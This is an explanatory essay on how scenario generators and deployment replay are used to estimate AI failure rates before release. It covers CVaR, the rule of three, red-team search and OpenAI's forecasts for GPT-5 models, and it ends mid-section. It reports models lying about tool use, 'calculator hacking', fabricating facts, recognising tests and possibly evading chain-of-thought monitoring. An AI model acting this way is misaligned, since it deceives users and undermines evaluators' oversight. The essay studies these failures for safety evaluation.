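# Scenario generators in AI risk evaluation: modelling the conditions a deployed system will meet

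## What a scenario generator is and what it must represent

A scenario generator is the part of an AI test that supplies the outside conditions: who the tested system deals with, which of its tools work, what things cost, and whether any of this changes during the test. It may be a simulator, a store of recorded conversations, a hand-written test suite or a language model that writes test cases. Before a system is released, evaluators use generators to estimate how often it will do something harmful or costly once people rely on it. This estimate depends on the conditions as well as the system, so changing the conditions changes the estimate even when the system stays the same.

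Suppose a company lets an AI agent buy its office supplies. The agent reads offers, negotiates by message, and pays through a service that holds the money until the goods arrive. Most sellers are honest, but about one in fifty takes the money and ships nothing. The payment service occasionally goes down, and the agent can then pay by irreversible bank transfer. In some months a shortage doubles prices, making honest quotes look like scams.

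All of these are exogenous conditions, meaning conditions the agent does not choose. The sellers are counterparties, and the fraudster is an adversary, a counterparty that chooses its actions to make the agent fail. The outage is a change in tool availability. The shortage is a regime, a lasting mode of the environment with its own probabilities for other conditions. For example, fraud may well be more common when goods are scarce.

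Existing tests and trials contain most of these ingredients. *Vending-Bench 2*, a benchmark built by Andon Labs and described by Epoch AI, has an agent run a simulated vending-machine business for a year, with adversarial suppliers, late or missing deliveries, and customers who want refunds. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source simulated market where agents for synthetic consumers deal with agents for synthetic businesses, and its makers use it to study manipulation, among other things. In Project Vend, Anthropic put an agent in charge of a real shop. Anthropic thinks the agent probably struggled in the first phase because it lacked the right tools, and for the second phase it added a customer-relationship system and improved the agent's inventory management and web search. A test that gives an agent tools it will lack in use, or withholds tools it will have, is a poor guide to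 how the agent will perform once deployed.

### Worlds, policies and trajectories

*Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026) uses the following notation. Each draw from the scenario generator, G, is a world, ω, which contains a full set of outside conditions for one test run. The policy, π, is the rule the tested system uses to choose actions based on the information available to it. Running π in ω produces a trajectory, τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T), which is the sequence of states and actions up to a horizon T.

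A world must contain facts and rules for how it responds to the agent. For example, a seller's reply depends on what the agent wrote, so the world must include a rule for how the seller replies, not just a script of replies.

Running the policy in many worlds gives a distribution over trajectories:

P(τ | π, G) = Σ_ω P_G(ω) · P(τ | π, ω)

The probability of a trajectory is the sum, over all worlds, of each world's probability under G times the trajectory's probability in that world. With a continuous range of worlds, the sum becomes an integral. Duffey also averages over uncertainty about what the institution values, but those values can stay fixed here. Every risk figure summarizes this distribution, which depends on P_G(ω) even if no one wrote P_G(ω) down.

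*Admissibility Alignment* is a single-author preprint by Duffey. Its notation is useful and mostly standard, but its larger framework, MAP-AI, has much less support. The framework's numerical results come from a toy simulation of two fixed policies, and Duffey did not test it on a real AI system.

The purchasing agent example shows how much P_G matters. Suppose that 2% of sellers are fraudulent, the payment service is down for 5% of orders, and the agent never detects fraud. It loses money permanently only when a fraudulent seller and an outage coincide. If the two are independent, this happens in 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% of orders. Now suppose that fraudsters wait for outages, so that 20% of sellers are fraudulent during an outage and about 1% at other times. Fraud still affects 2% of all orders and outages 5%, but the agent now loses money in 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% of orders, ten times as many. Because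 the frequency of each condition is the same in both cases, a generator must also represent how often the conditions occur together.

### Violation probability and CVaR

Two summaries of the trajectory distribution recur throughout the literature on risk. The violation probability is the share of trajectories that break a stated constraint C, such as "never lose more than $5,000 on one order". To estimate it, the evaluator draws N worlds, runs the agent once in each, and counts:

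p̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ 1{τᵢ violates C}

where 1{…} equals 1 for a run that breaks the constraint and 0 for any other.

Counting ignores how bad a violation is. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss in the worst stated fraction α of trajectories:

CVaR = (1/|I|) Σ_{i∈I} L(τᵢ)

where L is the loss and I holds the worst αN runs. With α = 5% and 100 runs, the evaluator sorts the runs by loss and averages the top five. Say those five lost $200, $300, $500, $1,000 and $8,000, and the other 95 lost nothing. CVaR is then $2,000, and the violation probability under the $5,000 rule is 1%. Had the worst order cost $80,000, the violation probability would still be 1%, while CVaR would jump to $16,400.

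Almost all of that $16,400 comes from one run, which is a good reason not to trust a CVaR from a hundred runs. Duffey asks for 95% confidence intervals on both quantities. He counts a policy as admissible only if its violation probability and CVaR stay under limits the institution has set, and he compares average performance only among admissible policies. In his two-regime example, two policies with nearly equal averages differ in violation probability and CVaR.

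### What no failures can show

The count is often zero, particularly for the harms people worry about most. If the true violation probability is p, the probability of seeing no violations in N independent runs is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is close to 3/N because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Zero violations in N independent runs therefore gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/N, a result known as the rule of three.

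Medical researchers have long applied the rule to side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30 and warns that detecting no events does not show that a treatment is harmless. The 3 applies only at 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for any confidence level, and at 99% the bound is about 4.6/N.

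*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the 3/N rule to AI tests. AdvBench, a widely cited set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to them, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or one in 174. If the true rate were one in a thousand, a test of that size would still produce no harmful answers 59% of the time, and reducing that chance below 5% would take about 3,000 prompts. Long simulations give much looser bounds because each run is so expensive that evaluators do only a few. Vending-Bench 2, for example, averages its score over five runs per model. This is not a flaw in the benchmark, which measures money, but an evaluator who saw no fraud losses in five such runs could conclude only that the chance of one in a simulated year is below about 45% (by the exact formula, since 3/N is a poor approximation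 for so few runs).

All of this assumes that runs are independent, but test cases seldom are, because evaluators often produce them in families by rewording a template. Kaur uses the standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation within a family. With 25 variants per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 3,000 cases carry about as much information as 880 independent ones. Kaur regards the correction as a rough guide and prefers to model the dependence directly.

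What counts as one run also matters. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts had a response worse than a fixed reference. Testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card did not give the number of bad responses. The published rate is per prompt, so it measures something slightly different from how often users will receive a bad response. The difference is far larger when an expert sends a hundred messages, each adapted to the last answer, which Kaur counts as one trial.

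Even if the runs are perfectly independent, it matters which distribution they came from. Kaur points out that a clean result on the test distribution Q limits the failure rate on Q, but places no limit on the rate under the deployment distribution P without some assumption that links the two. All the failures might lie in a region that is very rare under Q and very common under P.

In the office supplies example, an evaluator who treats fraud and outages as independent has a 37% chance of seeing no loss in 1,000 simulated orders, and would then report an upper bound of 0.3% on the loss rate. If real fraudsters wait for outages, the true rate is 1%, more than three times the bound, even though the evaluator's arithmetic is correct.

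Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, link testing to deployment explicitly by giving every scenario a weight. They describe scenarios along several axes, including the task, the tools, the social context and the severity of the consequences, and compute a weighted average of the system's results. If the weights match how often each scenario occurs in deployment, the average estimates deployment performance. If the evaluator gives severe scenarios more weight, Qi and colleagues call the result a risk-aware assessment rather than a pure estimate. Weights that match deployment define a base distribution, and weights that deliberately favour bad conditions define a stress distribution. Either is legitimate, provided the reader knows which one was used.

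### Finding failures and measuring them

Discovery means finding that a failure can happen, while estimation means measuring how often it happens under a stated distribution. Under Duffey's reporting rule, evaluators may search for failures however they like, but any rate they publish must come from a declared distribution. Otherwise, he argues, readers will take "failures were found" to mean that failures are likely.

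A search for failures concentrates its tests where failures occur. Suppose a red team, a group that attacks a system to expose its weaknesses, discovers that the purchasing agent pays by bank transfer during an outage. The team tries variations on this, and 40 of its 200 tests end in a loss, a failure rate of 20%. The same agent loses money on 0.1% of orders under the independent generator. The 20% mostly reflects how quickly the team found the weak spot and how long it kept testing there. *CART* (2026) describes an automated search of this kind, which uses fixed benchmark cases as starting points and concentrates on categories that keep yielding useful variants. The paper cautions that the share of tests in a category "is not an estimate of real-world prevalence".

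Allowing more attempts also raises the attack success rate. If one attempt succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker with 100 independent attempts against the same system succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate is meaningful only as an estimate of a defined quantity, and that defining it requires a criterion of success, a distribution over harmful requests, and the conditions under which the attacker works. They liken comparing rates that differ in these respects to comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another.

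An evaluator can work out the real rate from the search result only if they know how much more often the search visited each world than the base distribution would have. Importance sampling uses this ratio to reweight the results, but a red team that improvises rarely records enough to calculate it.

Discovery is still valuable. One reproduced loss proves that the agent can be robbed during an outage, which even a thousand clean runs could not rule out. The company can then fix the fallback without knowing how often it would have caused losses. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that failing to identify risks does not imply that the risks are low, since bugs often escape red teams, especially those with little access or few resources.

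Planners can use an estimate of how often a system will fail. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies an estimated failure probability by the expected number of queries to get an expected number of incidents. At 50,000 orders a year, the purchasing agent would lose money on 50 orders under the independent generator and 500 under the other. The paper's probabilities are averages over 90 prompts, with 9,000 generations per model. Those 90 equally weighted prompts are its scenario generator, so the calculation forecasts real incidents only where users send a similar mix.

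### Two meanings of the term

So far "scenario generator" has meant a probability model of conditions, but many recent papers use the term for a language model that writes test cases. Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, built one to test for deception, the gaming of evaluations and related behaviour. They started from a taxonomy of 7 risk categories and 20 subcategories, and wrote two or three seed templates by hand for each pairing of a risk with a type of scenario. An agent named the Scenario Generator then produced variations without seeing existing scenarios, using a high sampling temperature to make its output more varied. A critic checked every draft for realism, relevance and other qualities, and sent back any that too closely resembled an approved one. The resulting benchmark has over 1,000 scenarios, and detection rates ranged from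 14.45% to 72.72% across 11 models.

These percentages are averages over a distribution that nobody specified. It depends on the templates, the sampling temperature, the writing model's tendencies and the critic's rejections. Real use is repetitive, so requiring variety predictably underrepresents common cases. For example, a thousand actual orders might include 980 honest ones that closely resemble each other. Removing near-duplicates might leave five honest cases and five kinds of fraud, so fraud would make up half the test. This is sensible for discovery, and the resulting percentages can still rank models on the test set, but they do not predict how often something will happen in deployment.

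The same problem arises without a language model. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes an algorithm that generates scenarios for every regulation, performance metric and permitted action in an industry, then removes duplicates. The resulting set has no probabilities, so averaging over it gives every scenario the same weight by default. Some researchers say explicitly that they are not trying to match real frequencies. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026), for example, generates long user histories to study how agents deteriorate over many sessions, and disclaims any attempt to capture the full distribution of real behaviour. The researchers chose controlled pressure because they expected noisy production records to obscure the deterioration.

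### Kinds of generator, and where the probabilities come from

Duffey lists four forms that G can take in practice. They differ a good deal in where their probabilities come from.

- Simulators built from rules or physics. The builders set the probabilities, ideally by fitting them to known conditions.
- Learned world models, trained on records of past interactions. The probabilities come from the training data, and nobody can simply read them off.
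- Hybrids of real logs and synthetic stress cases. The logs bring frequencies with them, but someone has to decide how large a share the stress cases get.
- Curated suites of adversarial or red-team scenarios. Each scenario counts once unless someone assigns weights.

Duffey accepts any of these as long as the evaluator reports the generator's simplifications, what it was calibrated against and where it is known to fail. Where calibration is weak, he would read the results as "bounds under stated assumptions". Calling them bounds seems too generous, because a wrong generator can err in either direction. The purchasing agent's real rate was higher than the 0.3% its evaluator reported.

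Evaluators choose the distribution in three main ways. The first is to rerun recorded interactions with the new system, so that conditions appear as often as they did in the record. The second is to write down a probability model of how likely each condition is and how the conditions depend on each other, so that critics can dispute the numbers. The third is to write or search for dangerous scenarios, on the view that the failures worth preventing are too rare or too deliberate to turn up in recorded use or in samples from a probability model.

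## The case for replaying observed use

The main argument for replay is that an evaluator can easily get the distribution wrong. In the office supplies example, the loss rate differed tenfold depending on whether fraudsters waited for payment outages, and an evaluator who never thought of this would have assumed that fraud and outages were independent. If fraudsters do wait for outages, a new agent that reruns past orders will meet the two together as often as they really coincided, even if the evaluator never considered the possibility. The record also contains dependencies that nobody has identified yet.

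In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI turned this idea into a working method. They add that the usual tests inflate the failure rate, because people write or select prompts they expect to cause trouble, and that models can often recognise a test and may then behave differently. Real conversations largely avoid both problems.

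The claim covers only fairly common misbehaviour. The team still wants adversarial tests for rare and severe failures. According to a companion post, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), replay cannot be expected to measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000.

### How deployment simulation works

Call the model already in use Y and the unreleased candidate X. The method has five steps.

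1. The evaluators draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with Y. They keep each conversation up to and including the drawn message, and discard the rest. The part they keep is the prefix.
2. X writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment that resembles production.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the evaluators' list.
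4. The evaluators add any important discoveries to the list, freeze a grading prompt for each category, and count how many replies the grader flags. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. If the company releases X, the evaluators run the same graders on X's real traffic. They check whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the forecast direction, and how close the forecast rates came.

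Williams and colleagues write r_c(X → Y) for the rate of misbehaviour c when X answers prefixes from Y, and r_c(X) for the rate once people are using X. The method's one assumption is that

r_c(X) ≈ r_c(X → Y)

The stock of recorded prefixes replaces the P_G(ω) used earlier. The probabilities come from users, though nobody writes them down.

Replay can reveal failures that the record does not contain, because the model being tested responds afresh to the recorded conditions. GPT-5.1, for example, introduced what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues simulated that release afterwards and found that their audit would have caught the behaviour beforehand. They count this as limited evidence, since it concerns a single and rather common behaviour.

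### The test on GPT-5 models

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four are "Thinking" models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The team tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed or harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a tool. GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated and the real replies, and labelled only the last turn.

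The sample covers much less than all ChatGPT use. It includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team left out temporary chats, employees, enterprise customers, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and all use through the API, which other companies' software uses to call the models. For technical reasons, it also left out conversations with file attachments. A company's purchasing agent would probably run through the API or an enterprise account, so we can learn little about agents like it from the main results.

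Williams and colleagues made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on April 20, after deployment but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The paper scores the revised forecasts.

The forecasts were compared with two baselines. One was OpenAI's existing test of "challenging prompts", which consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and covers nine of the disallowed-content categories. The other was the naive guess that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model.

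### What the forecasts got right

In the best-known result, simulation correctly predicted whether a real rate would rise or fall from one model to the next 92% of the time, compared with 54% for challenging prompts. This comparison includes only the categories that both methods cover, and only rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Across all 20 categories, with the same threshold, simulation was right 84% of the time.

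Those first two percentages come from only 13 cases, of which simulation got 12 right and challenging prompts got 7. Three of the six misses for challenging prompts were ties in the extremism category, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the test, so the test predicted no change. When small changes are included, simulation's lead narrows to 20 of 27 against 16 of 27, but simulation doesn't need a purpose-built test set for each category.

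Simulation also forecasts the rate of misbehaviour itself. Across 60 pairs of category and deployment, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5. The high correlation is weak evidence of accuracy, because some misbehaviours are about a hundred times as common as others whichever model is in use, so any forecast that gets the ordering roughly right will correlate well. When calculated from the published GPT-5.4 rates, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates.

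### What they got wrong

Reusing the old rates was the rival that simulation failed to beat. The registered test scored each forecast p against the K flagged replies among N real ones:

loss = −(1/N) · [K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]

The loss is smallest when p equals the real rate, K/N. Simulation had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher (one-sided p-value of 0.66, where a real advantage would give a value near zero). The loss weights common behaviours heavily. The forecasts for fabricated facts and extremism were 2.5 and 3.5 times too low, respectively, yet the first error produced about forty times as much loss as the second.

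Six of the 20 categories show the range of results. The rates are per 100,000 replies, from Williams and colleagues.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
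| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, where the predicted rate was 21 times too low. A release team that trusted that forecast would have concluded that calculator hacking had nearly disappeared, when it was about to triple. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method as it stands.

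In their defence, they point out that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favours a forecast of no change. Simulation came closer than that forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5×, and in 3 of the other 9. This comparison favours simulation, because a forecast of no change is by definition wrong by at least 1.5× in those 11 categories. Release teams do most need to know about large changes, but before release nobody knows which categories will have them.

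Simulation estimated the rate better than challenging prompts did in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). This result is fragile, since the forecasts made before the release gave p = 0.13 and the blinded revision gave p = 0.006. Williams and colleagues then found an error in how they had handled the challenging prompts, and correcting it made that method perform better. They made this correction after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat the final p-value of 0.047 as confirmatory.

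They also registered the hypothesis that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour at a rate of about 0.003% or more, and the audit of its real traffic found none. With N of about 700,000, this threshold is 20/N, well above the 3/N of the rule of three. The threshold is higher because the team assumed that the audit would reliably detect a behaviour only after it had appeared ten times, and allowed for up to ten new behaviours at once. It is harder to establish whether the audit detects every behaviour that appears ten times.

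### Prefix error and environment error

A forecast can fail because people talk to the new model differently, or because the simulation does not behave like the real product. To separate the two, the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. In this run both the model and the prefixes are right, so any remaining gap from the real rate must come from the environment or from chance. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

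r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first bracket is the prefix error and the second is the environment error. The two can cancel. If the old prefixes double a rate and the environment halves it, the forecast is correct despite both errors. Williams and colleagues found some errors that partly offset each other.

The environment caused most of the error in the worst cases. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5× instead of 21×. The team suspects that the main cause of the environment error was a sampling pipeline that differed from the one serving real users, and says it has since fixed this. A harder problem is that many tools depend on things outside the conversation, such as web pages and files, which may have changed since it took place. Calculator hacking involves the browser tool, so this problem could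 plausibly explain its error, although the paper does not trace it to the tool.

Some of this difficulty is inherent in replay, because a log records only how the world responded to the old model's actions. When the new model does something different, the evaluator has to get the response from another source.

The small prefix error is encouraging for replay, since changes in what users ask are harder to reduce through engineering. However, it was measured across successive versions of one chat product, and Williams and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence about a release that gives the model substantially new abilities or tools.

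### Whether the model can tell it is in a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the evaluator measures behaviour that users will not see, and a larger sample does not correct the error.

Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways, all on GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model read each full run and judged whether the run came from real use or an evaluation. A monitor searched the chain of thought for explicit statements that this was an alignment test. Another monitor looked for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how the model's work will be graded or overseen. The conventional tests included coding benchmarks, a mathematics competition, and tests designed to provoke scheming or cheating.

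The detector classified 98.9% to 100% of runs from each group of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of production conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of simulated ones. Obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py, made the conventional tests easy to recognise. Many of the false alarms in production conversations came from people who were informally testing the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

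The chain of thought showed the same pattern. Metagaming appeared in 62–76% of runs on the alignment tests, compared with 0.12% of production conversations. Explicit awareness of an alignment test appeared in 1.2–26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of production conversations. On all three measures, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the production rate. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* concluded that the model does not realise it is being tested. That is a little too strong, because the detector could have missed cues that a more capable model would notice, and the monitors cover only what a model writes down.

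Results from a later model give some reason for caution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the flagship model it released in September, describes a simulation that replayed coding tasks from the company's own staff. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these runs. The rate was 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, on the same tasks, and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Because there is no separate figure for Astra in real use, it is unclear how much of the increase comes from flaws in the simulation and how much from Astra showing more evaluation awareness everywhere. OpenAI puts more weight on a direct comparison in which a judge model was given a real run and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated run 42.6% of the time, and 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

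Replay still looks better than the alternative. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found explicit evaluation awareness in 41–51% of its Astra runs, depending on how much reasoning the model did. Even so, evaluators cannot assume that evaluation awareness is low because the prompts are real, and have to check it again for every model.

### Objections and replies

OpenAI trains the model, writes the forecast, supplies the grader and holds the only data that could prove the forecast wrong. Williams and colleagues respond to this problem by registering forecasts and freezing the graders. Their paper does report results unfavourable to the method, which is some evidence that these safeguards work. They also want developers to publish forecasts and outcomes in system cards, so that outsiders can compare them.

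None of this protects against a bad grader, because the same grader produces both the forecast and the measured outcome. Suppose a model lies in 100 of every 100,000 replies and the grader detects half of the lies. The forecast and the measured outcome will both be 50, so the forecast will look perfectly calibrated even though the true number is 100. Williams and colleagues say that OpenAI had validated the graders for earlier system cards, but they acknowledge that detecting deception often depends on a chain of thought that reveals the model's intent.

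That dependence is becoming more of a problem. In its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, worried that future models might seem better behaved because they had learned to evade monitoring. It argued that checking this takes deep access to a developer's internal systems, which traditional pre-release evaluation does not provide. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, but some of this drop could be because its reasoning is harder to read. OpenAI does think many highly destructive actions would be obvious from the actions alone.

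Another objection is that the method regenerates only a single reply. The new model joins a conversation that the old model shaped, and the simulation stops before the user can react. If a seller persuades a purchasing agent over ten messages, the record shows only how he behaved towards the old agent. Williams and colleagues answer that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments. This answer is reasonable for offences that fit inside one reply, such as inventing a search result, but less convincing for harms that build up slowly. The real rate of encouraging emotional reliance was three times the forecast, which is consistent with the missing turns mattering, though the paper does not attribute the error to them. OpenAI lists multi-turn simulation as a possible improvement.

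Outsiders have no production logs to replay, but they can use public data. When OpenAI replayed WildChat, an open collection of older ChatGPT conversations, the estimates were less accurate than those from production logs but still informative. An auditor can therefore make a rough forecast without the company's help, but would need the company's data to check it against real use.

### Forecasts since the study

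OpenAI now includes deployment simulation in its release documents. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), it used GPT-5.5 conversations to forecast how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave in ChatGPT. It expected about the same amount of disallowed content overall, with sexual content up 40% (from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies) and bad responses on mental health down by roughly 40%. It also forecast about 30% fewer false claims of completed work. It found no calculator hacking in the simulation, but that result is less reassuring because the same behaviour was the method's worst miss on GPT-5.4.

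To forecast these changes, OpenAI compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, as the paper had done for its forecasts of direction. The comparison can cancel out environment error. If the environment halves every rate, true rates of 20 and 30 appear as 10 and 15, and the forecast is still a 50% increase. This works only when the environment distorts both models' rates by the same factor. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own traffic, the median environment error was 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for misaligned behaviour, and several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to attribute to chance.

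Comparisons of forecasts with outcomes have been slower to appear. OpenAI had also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but said in July that it could not fairly check them because the simulation pipeline had changed so much since then. It promised to make such checks a priority. The closest thing to a check in the July card covers coding by OpenAI's own staff. Simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously objectionable actions more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of internal use showed an increase of similar size. Some of the prefixes came from staff already using a near-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so this was not a clean forecast.

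For Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks and counted 34 serious flags, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI advises against treating this as a direct measure of safety outside the company, because staff and customers use the model differently. The card's sections on model safety and alignment contain no new forecast for ChatGPT and do not compare July's forecasts with how GPT-5.6 Sol later behaved.

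## The case for declaring a probability model

Replay takes its conditions from the record, so it cannot test a system under conditions that have never occurred. If the office supplies company has no orders from a shortage, rerunning old orders will not show how the purchasing agent would perform in one. An evaluator who writes the distribution down can include a shortage by stating how likely it is, how far prices rise and how much more fraud comes with it. These estimates may be wrong, but because they are written down, anyone can examine and dispute them.

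A written model also lets an evaluator compare two systems fairly. The evaluator draws one set of worlds and runs both systems in them, so neither gets easier sellers. Unlike a log, a model that includes sellers' replies can still supply a reply when a system does something new. Shabadi and Alur (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, similarly compare chains of AI agents that could do the same job. They feed every chain inputs from one stated distribution and look for the chain with the smallest losses in its worst cases.

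### Older uses of the method

Nuclear engineers needed declared probability models because there had been too few severe accidents to estimate their frequency by counting. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke a catastrophic failure into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities.

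Insurers use a closer analogue, the economic scenario generator, which simulates thousands of possible futures for interest rates, inflation and share prices. The insurer then counts the futures in which it could still pay its customers. Some of these generators switch between regimes. In 1989 James Hamilton modelled American output as moving between expansion and recession at fixed probabilities, and in 2001 Mary Hardy fitted a two-regime model to long-term stock returns for insurers that guarantee investments. Regimes matter to these insurers because bad months tend to come together, and a model that draws each month independently underestimates how often long slumps occur.

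### Building the joint distribution

For the purchasing agent, let r be the regime, u the state of the payment service and f whether the seller is a fraudster. The evaluator can write the probability of a world as

P_G(ω) = P(r) · P(u | r) · P(f | r, u)

and draw from left to right: first the regime, then the tools given the regime, then the adversary given both.

Suppose that 10% of orders fall in a shortage. In normal times, 1% of sellers are fraudulent and the payment service is down for 4% of orders. In a shortage, these figures are 11% and 14%. Fraud then affects 2% of all orders and outages affect 5%, as in the earlier versions of the example. Suppose that fraud and outages are independent within each regime. The agent loses money on 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.04% of normal orders and 0.11 × 0.14 = 1.54% of shortage orders, which averages 0.19% across all orders.

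This is nearly twice the 0.1% that came from treating fraud and outages as independent overall, because a shortage makes both more common. The example assumes that no fraudster watches for outages. If fraudsters do wait for them, the evaluator can include that in the last factor. About four fifths of the losses in the model come from shortages, so the company might reasonably switch the agent off during one.

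A Bayesian network extends the same construction to bigger models. It is a diagram of which conditions depend directly on which others, with a probability attached to each dependence. To draw one, the evaluator has to decide whether, for example, outages affect fraud.

### Where the numbers come from

Some parameters come from data. The payment service has a log of its outages, and the company may be able to find fraud rates for its industry. Records of attacks are much sparser. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, found that attackers publish little, and mostly about their successes, and that victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations.

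They therefore turned to expert judgement. Their nine models cover different kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. An attack has to get through several stages, so experts estimate the chance of passing each stage given success at the one before, and the model multiplies these chances to get the probability of success.

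Nine cybersecurity experts supplied the estimates for one model, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies. For each factor, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and estimated again. They did this for several levels of AI capability, each defined by the hardest benchmark task the AI could solve, so the model includes attackers with better AI than existed at the time. An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), used this approach with eleven experts and a single factor, the chance of developing and deploying malware successfully.

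Experts are slow and expensive, so for the other eight models the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different experts. On the ransomware model, which had both human and LLM answers, the LLM's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These errors compound because the factors are multiplied together. If three of the four factors were each 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. The human panel's estimate of how much AI increases total risk was sometimes more than ten times the LLM's.

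Estimated risk was higher with the AI of the time than without it in seven of the nine models, and lower in the other two. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to the LLM giving narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline, which pulls the average down. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and publish them so that experts can pinpoint their disagreements.

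Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, are more optimistic about LLM panels. They hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to predict it from the other agents' scores. The two frontier models they used were off by about 4 to 6 percentage points on average. However, the panellists' plausible ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Predicting a benchmark score from similar scores is also probably much easier than predicting how many criminals will take up ransomware.

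Lorenz and Fritz's stronger argument is that an LLM panel can repeat its work. In one ransomware study, the LLM estimates differed systematically from the human ones. The written reasons showed that the question did not make clear what the panel should take as given, and after Lorenz and Fritz reworded it, the estimates were consistent. Human panels can also find this kind of mistake, but few evaluators have the resources to reconvene one.

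#### Borrowing from something similar

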